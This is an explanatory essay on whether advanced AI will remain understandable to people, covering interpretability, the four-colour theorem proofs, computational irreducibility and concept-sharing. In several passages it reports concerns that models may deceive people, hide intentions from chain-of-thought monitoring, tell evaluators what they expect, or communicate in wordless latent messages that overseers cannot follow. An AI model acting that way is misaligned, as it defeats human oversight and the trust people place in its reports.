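# Will advanced AI stay understandable to people, and would pausing development help us understand it?

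## What it means to understand an AI system

The artificial intelligence (AI) behind today's chatbots and coding assistants runs on neural networks. A neural network is, in effect, a very long calculation. It converts an input such as a question into numbers, repeatedly combines them with a fixed set of numbers called parameters, and converts the result into an output, usually the next word or piece of a word. Large models have billions of parameters. The intermediate numbers a network computes while processing an input are called activations.

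Developers train a network's parameters rather than picking them by hand. They start with random values, feed in a passage of text, and compare the network's prediction of the next word with the actual next word. An algorithm then calculates which small change to each parameter would have improved the prediction, and makes all the changes at once. After a great many rounds, the network writes fluent text. Later training is broadly similar, but uses a score for a whole answer. In mathematics, a proof-checking program can supply that score at no cost. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) gives this as one reason why AI made its decisive advance there.

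No one writes the procedure that a finished neural network follows. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), developers need only design the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. In ordinary software, by contrast, programmers write the functions themselves. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in *The Urgency of Interpretability*: a food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer put that function in. He compares training an AI system to growing a plant. The gardener chooses the species and the trellis, but the plant's exact shape is still hard to predict or explain.

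### Four things one might understand

"Understanding AI" can mean understanding a result the AI produced, such as what a new theorem states, or understanding why that result holds. It can also mean understanding the internal process that led the system to the result, or knowing how the system will behave in situations nobody has tried yet. A person can have any one of these kinds of understanding without the others, but people often switch between them when arguing about AI.

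Take a result without its reason. After an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra, in July 2026, the mathematician Akhil Mathew told Fortune (2026) that current models give the "how" without the "why": one can check the answer, but there is no story to tell. (The "how" here is the sequence of steps on the page. What happened inside the model is a separate matter, and the steps do not reveal it.)

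People can also understand the reason for an AI system's answer without knowing anything about the process that produced it. An OpenAI model refuted a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can recur among points in a plane. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model used mathematical tools that experts already had, and people cleaned up its argument to make it convincing. People could follow the argument without looking at the model's activations.

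Even when a network does simple arithmetic, how it reaches the answer can be unclear. Researchers trained a small network to do modular addition, in which 9 o'clock plus 5 hours makes 2 o'clock. A person would add and carry, but the network had learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers understood this method only in retrospect. This work is part of interpretability, the research that tries to explain how a trained model produces its behaviour, chiefly by examining its internal workings. Much of this research looks for features, which are patterns in the model's activations that correspond to something a person can name, such as a city or a coding error.

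Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and this text, called the chain of thought, is another source of evidence. Monitorability is how well a human or AI reader can tell what a model is doing, and why, from its written reasoning and actions. It depends a good deal on whether the text is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the result, or merely plausible.

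Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as better control. This standard is demanding, but it is useful because a test can show whether someone meets it. People can also predict a system's behaviour from experience alone, as they do when they use a pocket calculator without knowing its circuits. But these predictions can fail when conditions change. For example, some image models recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Someone who knew only such a model's score on those photographs would have little warning that it might fail to recognise a fish in the sea.

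Amodei is more worried when a system might deceive people, because they then cannot trust its outward behaviour as evidence. But knowing the process that produces the behaviour does not guarantee that people can predict it either. Amodei lists cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a few written rules, among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail.

### Checking a result and grasping it

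Checking a result means confirming that each step follows from the ones before. Grasping it means seeing why it is true, well enough to explain it to someone else. Extending it means using the idea to solve a different problem. Henri Poincaré distinguished checking from grasping a century ago. In a remark that Gamburd cites, he said that knowing no obstacle blocks a route is not the same as knowing the reasons for taking it.

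Understanding a proof seems to require much less detail than checking it. Thurston observes in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that one specialist can often convey the solution of a significant problem to another in minutes, while the same solution takes an hour to present as a talk and hours or days to read as a paper of 15 or 20 pages. The most detailed version is a formal proof, written so that a computer program such as Lean can check every step. Hartnett explains in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that such programs let people break a problem into small pieces, solve them one at a time and put them back together with confidence that each piece is correct.

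### The four-colour theorem

For fifty years, mathematicians have been able to check the four-colour theorem far better than they can grasp it. The theorem, which Francis Guthrie conjectured in 1852, states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border share a colour.

The basic strategy goes back to Alfred Kempe in 1879. He supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. By Euler's formula, it contains a country with at most five neighbours. If that country has three or fewer, you can remove it, use four colours for the smaller map that remains, and put the country back with a colour still free for it. If it has four, you may have to swap some colours first to free one. In both cases the map needs only four colours, which contradicts the assumption. Kempe believed that swapping also dealt with five neighbours,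 but eleven years later Percy Heawood showed that it does not.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's successful 1976 proof replaces the single country with a long list of small clusters of countries, called configurations. The list has to be unavoidable, meaning that any smallest five-colour map would contain at least one configuration from it. Each configuration also has to be reducible, which roughly means that if the rest of the map can be coloured with four colours, one can adjust that colouring until it extends across the configuration too. No smallest five-colour map can contain a reducible configuration, so no such map exists.

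Testing for reducibility is the laborious part. It requires going through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around each configuration, of which there are 31 for a ring of six countries but 199,291 for a ring of fourteen. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the computer's output for one of the harder configurations would take a person about five years of 40-hour weeks (Wilson, 2016, *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*). The table gives the number of configurations in each version of the proof, using counts from Wilson and from the newest proof, *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026).

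| Version | Configurations | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken's preprint, 1976 | 1,936 | First correct proof; about 1,200 hours of computer time |
| The same proof as published, 1977 | 1,482 | Duplicates and redundant cases removed |
| Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas, 1997 | 633 | Computers check both halves of the argument |
| First formal proof, 2005 | 633 | The proof checker Coq verifies the 1997 argument |
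| Steinberger, 2009 | 2,822 | Uses only a simpler kind of reducibility |
| Six-author proof, 2026 | 8,202 | Finds many configurations in every map, not just one |

(Accounts of the first proof differ. Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, gives 1,476 configurations, *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) gives 1,834, and Appel and Haken later got the list down to 1,405.)

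The weakest part of the 1976 proof of the four-color theorem was the part people had done by hand. The four mathematicians who produced the 1997 version first tried to verify the original proof and, in Wilson's account, gave up after a week. They worried less about reducibility than about the argument that the list of configurations was unavoidable, which relied on 487 hand-applied rules and which nobody had independently checked in full. They spent a year on a new proof with 32 rules and used a computer to check unavoidability as well.

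Doubts about the software remained. Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof* that rerunning a program is weak evidence, because the most common errors are the programmer's and recur on every run. Gonthier therefore formalised the whole theorem in about 60,000 lines. Steinberger (2009) remarks in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* that a sceptic need only read the file with the definitions and the statement of the theorem. A person still has to read that short file, because a program can verify a flawless proof of the wrong statement. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a 2026 call for norms on AI in the field, warns that automated methods can produce plausible but unreliable arguments, including formalised ones.

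The four colour theorem is about as certain as anything in mathematics, but whether people understand it is a separate question. Thurston thought the controversy of the 1970s had little to do with doubt about the theorem, and came from a continuing desire to understand the proof. Ian Stewart complained that the answer looked like a "monstrous coincidence". Appel and Haken had designed the program themselves, so they knew the process as well as the result, but they lacked a satisfying reason for it. They also could not always predict what the program would do, because it combined the tricks they had given it into strategies they had not expected. Heinrich Heesch, who developed much of the method, was in nearly the reverse position, since he could judge by eye whether a configuration was reducible, with at least 80 per cent accuracy.

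The 2026 version suggests that a shorter proof is not always a better understood one. It has more than five times as many configurations as the published 1977 proof, but it also yields a much faster way of colouring maps. For *n* countries, the number of steps grows like *n* log *n*, compared with *n*² for the 1997 method. For a thousand countries, constant factors aside, that is roughly ten thousand steps instead of a million. The speed comes from a new insight, that reducible configurations also occur in the "flat" regions that earlier proofs had ignored. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that the team is now applying its techniques to maps on other surfaces, such as a doughnut. The mathematicians can therefore extend the proof without having the simple reason they wanted, and Carsten Thomassen, one of the six, is still looking for a proof that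 needs no computer. Even formal checking brought some insight as well as certainty, because Gonthier found new mathematics while spelling out every step.

### Who has to understand

By the strictest definition, people understand an AI system only if one person can follow all of it. Gamburd traces this ideal to Enlightenment thinkers, who valued mathematics as knowledge that anyone with patience could verify without relying on authority. The computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem fails that test, and in practice so does much else that mathematicians accept. Thurston describes mathematicians citing theorems whose proofs they have not read in full, relying on what is generally known in their field.

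A looser answer is that a community can understand something even if no single member understands all of it. When Appel and Haken submitted their proof of the four color theorem, one referee examined the reducibility half and another the unavoidability half. Fields Medalist Peter Scholze also emphasizes community, saying in a comment published by Universiteit Leiden (2026) that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding and that it can thrive only in a community of human researchers.

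People may also understand something when machines do part of the work. The computer checks in the 2026 four-colour proof cover more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods, and Inoue and colleagues say that no human needs to look at the configurations. They still intend people to read and understand the argument. Its lemmas state what output a program produces from a given input, and the reader can reason from that result. Such a lemma is an abstraction layer, a simplified description that lets people use or reason about a system without knowing its details.

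The machine-aided standard seems acceptable as long as somebody understands the top layer. Gamburd puts the turning point where nobody does, and fears that AI is close to it. For example, in September 2026, soon after OpenAI published its 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow, with 616,000 lines of Lean, nobody was known to have read it in full. The choice between these standards matters less for the models themselves, because no person or community, with or without machines to help, has a full account of how a large model works.

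### AI in December 2026

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. As of December 2026, they can work for long stretches with little supervision, alone or in large teams. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have helped to prove some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. It could make AI systems change faster than people can study them.

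Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and suggests that democracies with a lead of a year or two in AI could use part of it to work on interpretability before advancing further. Others want a pause, in which developers would stop training more capable models for a set time or until some condition is met. A milder option, pacing, would slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. All of these proposals assume that extra time would lead to understanding, which is far from obvious.

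## The case that AI will outrun human understanding

Some writers expect advanced AI to be permanently beyond human understanding, in which case a pause would do little to help us understand it. Others expect people to fall further behind without ever reaching a hard limit, and a pause could at least help with that.

Ted Chiang's *Catching crumbs from the table* (2000), a one-page science-fiction story in the journal *Nature*, takes the form of an editorial set 25 years after the journal last received any original research. By then science is done by "metahumans", whose brains were altered by gene therapy before birth and who share their findings through a digital link that ordinary brains cannot use. Human scientists translate metahuman papers, take metahuman devices apart and observe metahuman laboratories from a distance, using metahuman detectors that no human quite understands. They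 do learn from this work, and experiments have recently confirmed one interpretation of some ten-year-old genetics papers. The editorial ends with the hopeful reminder that ordinary humans invented the technology that made metahumans possible. The story is fiction, not evidence, but it gives a fairly exact picture of falling behind, in which people still come to understand discoveries, but only partly and years later.

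The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any person, would make some decisions for which no explanation is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Suppose a lender's neural network weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred, with all the network's parameters, would not be much use to anyone. One that names only the top two would be readable but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. Yampolskiy grants that people can fully explain simple programs, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe.

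A lot depends on "100%" here. An engineer who blames a bridge collapse on a cracked bolt leaves out nearly everything about the bridge, but can still be right if a sound bolt would have prevented the collapse. The lender could check how often the two named facts alone lead to the same decision. If they do for 99 applicants in 100, the short explanation is good enough for many purposes, but it doesn't account for the decision on the remaining applicant.

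Yampolskiy also treats an ideal explanation as a proof that a decision is correct. A chess program could explain giving up its queen by showing that the move forces checkmate in 12 moves. But this explains why the move is good, not how the program found it. Yampolskiy then uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in a given formal system. If decisions correspond to statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. This step seems weak. An AI system reaches each decision by a finite calculation, and a record of that calculation would explain the decision completely, even though some truths of arithmetic can't be proved in a given system and nobody could read the record.

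Other people worry about this without claiming to have a theorem. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes AI as "grown more than designed", much as Amodei does. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside such a system, as neuroscientists do in the brain, but "its overall action evades a description we can fully understand". Pachocki adds that training results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. He wants developers to slow down, partly because their methods for monitoring them are not good enough.

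Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, of the Swiss university EPFL, gave a similar warning in 2026. According to Tech Edition's *Microsoft warns that understanding of AI may be slipping*, they want people to understand AI well enough to oversee it meaningfully, though not in every detail, and fear that people are losing even that understanding. This standard is much lower than Yampolskiy's, so failing to meet it would be more alarming.

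### Size

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit number, would take up 2 trillion bytes. Someone who reads English at 250 words a minute takes in about 1,500 bytes a minute. At that rate, reading the file once would take 1.3 billion minutes, or about 2,500 years without sleep, and the reader would have seen only a list of numbers.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) separates opacity in practice from opacity in principle. Size alone makes a system opaque only in practice, because a competent person could follow it if it had fewer parts. A system is opaque in principle when nobody is in a position to understand it, for example because it rewrites its own program while it runs.

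Even then, a simple description may exist. The air in an office contains more than 10²⁵ molecules, over ten trillion times the number of parameters in the example. *Prediction* (2010) notes that each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. But we can use the ideal gas law, *pV* = *NkT*, without following any molecule. It relates the air's pressure *p*, volume *V* and temperature *T* to the number of molecules *N* (*k* is a constant). Temperature reflects the molecules' average energy of motion, and an average over so many molecules hardly fluctuates.

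Neural networks may be harder to summarize than a gas. Averages describe a gas well because its molecules are nearly interchangeable. Swapping two oxygen molecules changes nothing, but swapping two parameters in a trained network may well change its output, because training adjusted each one separately. The closest thing a language model has to a temperature is perhaps its average error in predicting text, which is useful but reveals very little about whether the model will lie about a particular bug. The gas example shows that a huge system can have a short description that is good for many purposes, but not that a neural network has one for the purposes people care about most.

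Small systems can also be hard to understand. Biologists have mapped the complete wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, but the map is not enough to understand the worm (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*). So size is probably not the main obstacle.

### Functions with no short description

An explanation that a person can hold in mind has to be much shorter than the thing it explains. Yampolskiy therefore compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing information, and points out that some files cannot be compressed at all. A counting argument proves that this is true of nearly all possible files.

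There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, where each bit is a 0 or a 1. Shortening a string by more than *k* bits requires a description of fewer than *n* − *k* bits. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1 such descriptions, and each can stand for only one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than *k* bits. For example, fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits, however long the strings are and whatever language the descriptions use.

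The same holds for functions. A function that gives a yes-or-no answer to every combination of seven yes-or-no inputs can be written as a string of 128 answers, one for each of the 2⁷ combinations. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and almost none of them has a description much shorter than the full list of answers.

Training does not pick functions at random. If it did, no amount of time would help people find a short explanation of a typical trained network. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained small networks on these seven-input functions. They gave a network the right answers for 64 of the 128 possible inputs, trained it until it made no errors on those, and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the first 64 answers perfectly, and picking one of them at random does no better than chance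 on the rest. The networks did much better than chance when the right function was simple.

This seems to be because networks favour simple functions even before training. When Mingard and colleagues set a network's parameters at random, the probability of getting any particular function fell exponentially with its complexity, which roughly cancelled the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity rose. When they weakened this preference by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range, the trained networks did significantly worse on simple functions. All the networks did badly on very complex functions.

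Mingard and colleagues did not test language models, but there is a more general reason to think that language models are not random functions either. Knowing a random function's answers to some questions does not help predict its answers to others, so a model that does well on questions it has never seen must have picked up some regularity. People may still be unable to understand that regularity. Much of what a language model has learned is probably particular facts, such as which towns lie on which rivers, that do not follow from any principle, and some things are very hard to predict even though they have very short descriptions.

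### Computational irreducibility

A formula can predict where a single planet orbiting a star will be in a thousand years without calculating its positions in between. Stephen Wolfram argues that many systems allow no such shortcut, a property he calls computational irreducibility. To find out what these systems will do, you have to run them step by step or do another calculation about as long.

The cellular automaton Rule 110 is a standard example. It is a row of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A table with eight entries describes the rule completely. But with a suitable starting row, it can carry out any calculation that a computer can, so there is no general shortcut for predicting its future.

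In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram applies the idea to neural networks. He argues that training typically homes in on "some quite wild computation" that happens to give the right results, rather than an explainable mechanism. He also thinks irreducibility will always leave science with surprises, but he expects AI to help find "pockets of computational reducibility", where shortcuts exist (quoted on the blog New Savanna, 2024).

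If Wolfram is right, people will never be able to predict everything an advanced AI system does without running it. This matters for safety, because developers want to know what a system will do before it acts. But people can still explain a good deal about an irreducible system. They can know its rule exactly, as they do with Rule 110. After a run, they can trace which earlier cells made a given cell black. They can sometimes also prove that something will never happen, such as a black cell appearing after an all-white row under Rule 110.

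Approximate prediction is sometimes possible too. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, grouped the cells of automata into blocks and looked for a rule that the blocks follow. They found that some irreducible automata become predictable at this coarser level, because the coarse rule leaves out small-scale detail. *Prediction* lists Rule 110 among them. But a coarse description of an AI would have to keep the details that matter, such as whether the system is deceiving someone, and no theorem guarantees that a predictable description of this kind exists.

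### Concepts with no human word

Even a short, useful description might rely on ideas that people do not have. Hewitt and colleagues assume that humans and machines divide the world into different concepts. In 2016, the program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a general concept lay behind the move, and write that people have yet to understand it. They expect the gap to widen as systems become more capable, because people by definition do not yet know how to do what only those systems can do.

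Hewitt and colleagues also warn against assuming that a machine's concept is the same as a similar human one. OpenAI researchers found a single activation that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rename it to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways.

But people may still be able to describe a concept that has no word yet. Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any machine concept, even if only at tedious length, and they propose inventing words for the useful ones. They added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model, and adjusted only the numbers that represent the word until it stood for whatever Gemma rates as a good answer. When they asked for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe, using the new word for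 "good", Gemma's answer was effusive. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, Gemma refused to give a recipe at all. Across 50 answers of each kind, Gemma rated its own answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for good ones and 3.2 when asked for ones that were not good. So people could use the word before they knew what it meant, and then work out in plain English part of what it meant, which is that Gemma rates rich language highly and refusals poorly.

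It is not clear how far this can go. Hewitt and colleagues say that a learner has to be within reach of a new concept, which is why a project to teach chess concepts from the program AlphaZero used four top grandmasters. Yampolskiy thinks some concepts will be out of reach for everyone, and suggests that these include any that would require an IQ above 250. That number means little, because an IQ score compares a person with other people, and 250 would be ten standard deviations above average, or rarer than one person in 10²³ on the usual bell curve. The underlying worry is more reasonable. A four-year-old cannot follow quantum physics however patiently a physicist explains it, and nobody has shown that adults have no similar limit. But the four-year-old may well follow it at twenty, and adults can also learn over many years and build on each other's work.

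### Selection for results

Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones. Proof checkers make a proof's correctness easy to score, but scoring whether it helps a reader understand the theorem is much harder. So clarity could lag behind capability even if the two never conflicted.

Yampolskiy thinks explainability and performance conflict, because an AI system that made only decisions it could explain would sometimes have to pass over the best one. This is possible, since restricting the options can never improve the best one available, but the loss could be large or zero, and Yampolskiy does not estimate it. Selecting a system for its results also doesn't always make it obscure. Nobody selected the small modular-addition network for clarity, and researchers still worked out its Fourier method. That network is a counterexample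 to the strongest reading of Wolfram's "wild computation", though it is very small compared with a frontier model.

Developers could in principle fix the problem of selection by rewarding clarity directly, but that could make things worse, because an explanation that reads well may not be faithful. Pachocki says OpenAI has tried not to supervise its models' chains of thought, so that training gives them no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Even so, he reports that the company can rely on this written reasoning less and less.

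### Messages that are not in words

AI agents that work in teams usually write to each other in ordinary language, which people can read. Horvitz and West warn that agents may drift towards more efficient ways of communicating that are harder to follow. They call the result interactional opacity. According to TechRadar, the agents would still behave coherently with one another, but people would find their behaviour harder to interpret.

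Researchers are already building AI systems that communicate without words. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 methods for passing one language model's internal numbers directly to another. These methods are attractive because the numbers can carry more information than a token, which is a word or piece of a word. Choosing one token from a typical vocabulary conveys at most about 15 to 17 bits. The model's internal state behind that choice often consists of 4,096 or more numbers, which at 32 bits each is at least 131,000 bits of raw capacity. It can include the alternatives the model did not choose and how likely each was. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of sending the numbers, because raw capacity is not the same as useful information and a message can contain many tokens. Sending the numbers directly can also save time, since the first model does not have to write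 a message and the second does not have to read it.

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) presents one such system, Interlat, in which a sender and a receiver exchange only internal states, and includes a way to generate shorter wordless messages. The experiments involved only two agents, with no tools or extended debate, so they were much simpler than research by large teams of agents. Liu finds that wordless messages work best between closely matched models, and that text is better when different organisations' systems have to work together or when people need to check what the systems are doing. According to Liu, the field has settled on using text for final answers and wordless messages for some of the intermediate communication. However, people overseeing these systems may most need to see the intermediate messages.

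This argument depends more than the others on choices that developers have yet to make. They can keep agents writing in text, which is slower, or record the agents' internal states and try to build tools to interpret them. Horvitz and West recommend encouraging communication that people can follow.

### Research faster than people can read

Horvitz and West use the term "operational opacity" for what may happen when AI systems design other AI systems in cycles that people cannot keep up with. People could then see and measure the results, but not what produced them. Pachocki has "a strong expectation" that the recent speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

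People could fall behind because AI agents may write far more than anyone can read. If a thousand agents each wrote ten times as fast as a person reads, one person could read only one word in 10,000. However, people have always followed research without reading all of it. The head of a large laboratory reads summaries, asks questions and checks a few results closely, which works if the summaries are true and the right results are checked. Experiments also need computer time, so findings cannot pile up as fast as text does.

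The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in mid-August, and that several teams stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents now handle much of that work. But more than half of the successful agent tasks that took four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once, and researchers delegated very little high-level planning to agents. So in the summer of 2026 people were still following at least part of the work. This may not last, and a person who steps in does not necessarily understand the rest of what the agent did.

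Horvitz and West suggest requiring AI systems that develop other AI systems to produce explanations as they go. They also raise the possibility that "we will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". The physicist Matthew Schwartz expects the desire to explain AI's successes in simple terms to become "harder and harder to satisfy", and considers that desire short-sighted and human-centred. His attitude may be sensible for a scientific model whose predictions researchers can test, but it is riskier for the systems Horvitz and West have in mind, which could learn to give evaluators the answers they expect.

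## The case that people will keep up

People already depend on many things that nobody fully understands, and optimists see no reason why AI should be different. They make several arguments, some much better than others.

### Abstraction layers

Probably nobody can explain everything that happens between pressing a key and seeing a web page change, from the physics of the transistors upwards. People can still build and repair computers, because each person works on one layer and relies on a simple description of the layer below.

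On the internet, for example, the basic system, IP, carries data in small packets and can lose some or deliver them out of order. A second system, TCP, runs on top of IP. It numbers the data and resends any piece that the receiving computer does not confirm has arrived. Someone writing a chat program can therefore ignore packets.

This works because TCP has a contract, a description of what it does but not how. Roughly, the data arrives complete and in order, or the program gets an error. Engineers can test whether a version of TCP meets the contract. If it doesn't, they can record the packets and look for the fault, because some people understand the layer below.

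The programmer Joel Spolsky argued in his blog post *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002) that all but the most trivial of such layers "leak", meaning that details of the lower layer sometimes show through. For example, TCP cannot hide a cut cable from the programs that use it, and a database may take thousands of times longer to answer one query than another with exactly the same meaning.

Arithmetic can also expose details that programming languages usually hide. In most languages, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. Computers usually store such numbers in binary, to 53 significant digits. One tenth has no finite binary form, just as one third has no finite decimal form, so the computer stores the nearest number it can, which is slightly more than 0.1. The stored version of 0.2 is also slightly too big. Near 0.3, the numbers a computer can store are 2⁻⁵⁴ apart, or about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷.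 The sum of the two stored numbers falls exactly halfway between two of these, and the standard rule for ties picks the upper one in this case. The computer stores 0.3 as the lower one, so a program that checks whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3 finds that it doesn't.

This result surprises people, but they can explain it completely, because a published standard specifies how the computer rounds. Spolsky still concluded gloomily that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning", since somebody has to know the lower layer when an abstraction leaks. Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* replies that large programs would be unmaintainable without abstractions. Both points seem right. Layers let most people ignore the details as long as a few people can examine them.

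Developers can write down how they want a model to behave, but training only pushes the model towards that description. If the model does something strange, there may be nobody who understands its inner workings well enough to find the cause. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, suggests a partial substitute for that understanding. Programmers often treat a program's tests as its de facto specification, and people can also understand a system through its goals, inputs and results. But Kroll describes how engineers of safety-critical systems start from properties that must *always* hold, such as an aircraft's control surfaces responding to the pilot. Tests alone cannot establish such a property for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens, far too many to test.

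Building a dependable layer around a model is much easier than finding one inside it. If the software that runs the model has no network connection, the model cannot send an email, whatever its activations are. Engineers can specify, test and repair that software as they would any other. Inside the model, the natural candidates for a layer are features and other descriptions of groups of activations. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that fine-grained internal data probably won't let people predict an advanced system, for much the same reason Wolfram gives, but that coarser descriptions have a realistic chance of doing so. No one has yet produced a coarse description of a frontier model that engineers can rely on as they rely on TCP.

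### Whether anything is beyond people

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that people can understand anything that any other being can. His argument starts from the fact that computers are universal, which means that an ordinary laptop, given enough time and memory, can run any program that a supercomputer can. Deutsch thinks the same is true of human minds. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that all our hardware limits "boil down to speed and memory capacity", and that technology can extend both. If so, people might take longer than AI to understand something, but they could still understand it.

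The philosopher Colin McGinn disagrees. In a 1989 paper on consciousness, he calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. He thinks human minds are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. In *Interrogative Closure*, he adds that we may be unable even to ask the right question, like a child who wants to know when dreaming becomes waking. People in that position would not notice, which makes the claim very hard to test.

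The title of a reply to McGinn, *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), separates finding an explanation eerie from being unable to understand it. Even if an explanation strikes everyone as eerie, people may still be able to state, use and check it, as many physicists do with quantum mechanics. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* takes McGinn's side in spirit, on the grounds that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. But natural selection didn't design us to do calculus either, and people learned it. The evolutionary argument shows that we have no guarantee of understanding everything, but it doesn't show that anything is beyond our understanding.

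Deutsch's argument has a gap too, because being able to run any program is not the same as being able to understand it. Someone with a pencil could in principle run a language model by hand. For a model with a trillion parameters, each token would take about two trillion arithmetic steps, or around 63,000 years at one step a second. The person would then have the next token but no idea why the model produced it. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* includes a similar objection, that the understanding may belong to the person and the pencil together rather than to the person. The argument also assumes that every good explanation can be broken into pieces small enough for a human mind to take in. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from anything about computers.

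The dispute may matter less in practice than it seems to, because even if Deutsch is right, an explanation that takes 500 years to learn would not help anyone decide whether to release a model next month.

### Whether AI will share our concepts

People could learn to understand AI systems much more quickly if the systems mostly used concepts that people already have. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a general reason to expect this. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but you only need to know its angle to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2021 post, splits the hypothesis into three claims. First, most physical systems have a short summary that contains everything relevant to things far away. Second, these summaries are the concepts that people use every day. Third, many different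 kinds of mind will learn roughly the same concepts.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem related to the third claim. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may use different hidden variables to explain them. *X*₁ and *X*₂ could be the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Alice's variable, Λ, is the temperature, and it has two special properties:

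- **Mediation:** once you know the temperature, the details of one part tell you nothing more about the other. In symbols, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** you can work out the temperature from either part alone, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

Bob can use any variable that also satisfies mediation, so his variable must account for everything the two parts have in common. That includes the temperature, because either part reveals it. Some function will therefore extract the temperature from Bob's variable, however strange his concept is. Conversely, Alice can be sure of a translation only if each part alone determines her variable, because Bob could use the whole of *X*₁ or the whole of *X*₂ as his. Both results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

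This is a reason for optimism about finding human concepts in an AI, but a weaker reason to think that people will understand the AI's new concepts. Understanding those requires a translation from our concepts to the AI's, so we need to be the ones with a variable that accounts for everything the two parts share. The theorem also assumes that both sides make the same predictions, but a superhuman system is superhuman partly because it predicts better than we do. And the theorem doesn't limit how hard the translation is to compute.

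A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* made a similar point with the number zero, which some ancient cultures lacked. We might be a "pre-0 culture" with respect to something an AI discovers. Wentworth partly concedes this in a reply to another commenter. He says people on a tropical island may never need a concept of snow, but two minds that both have the concept will not have slightly different versions of it. Even human concepts can be hard to share, though. Traditional Polynesian navigators picture a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, and track its position against the stars as they sail. Some Western anthropologists mistook it for an emergency refuge.

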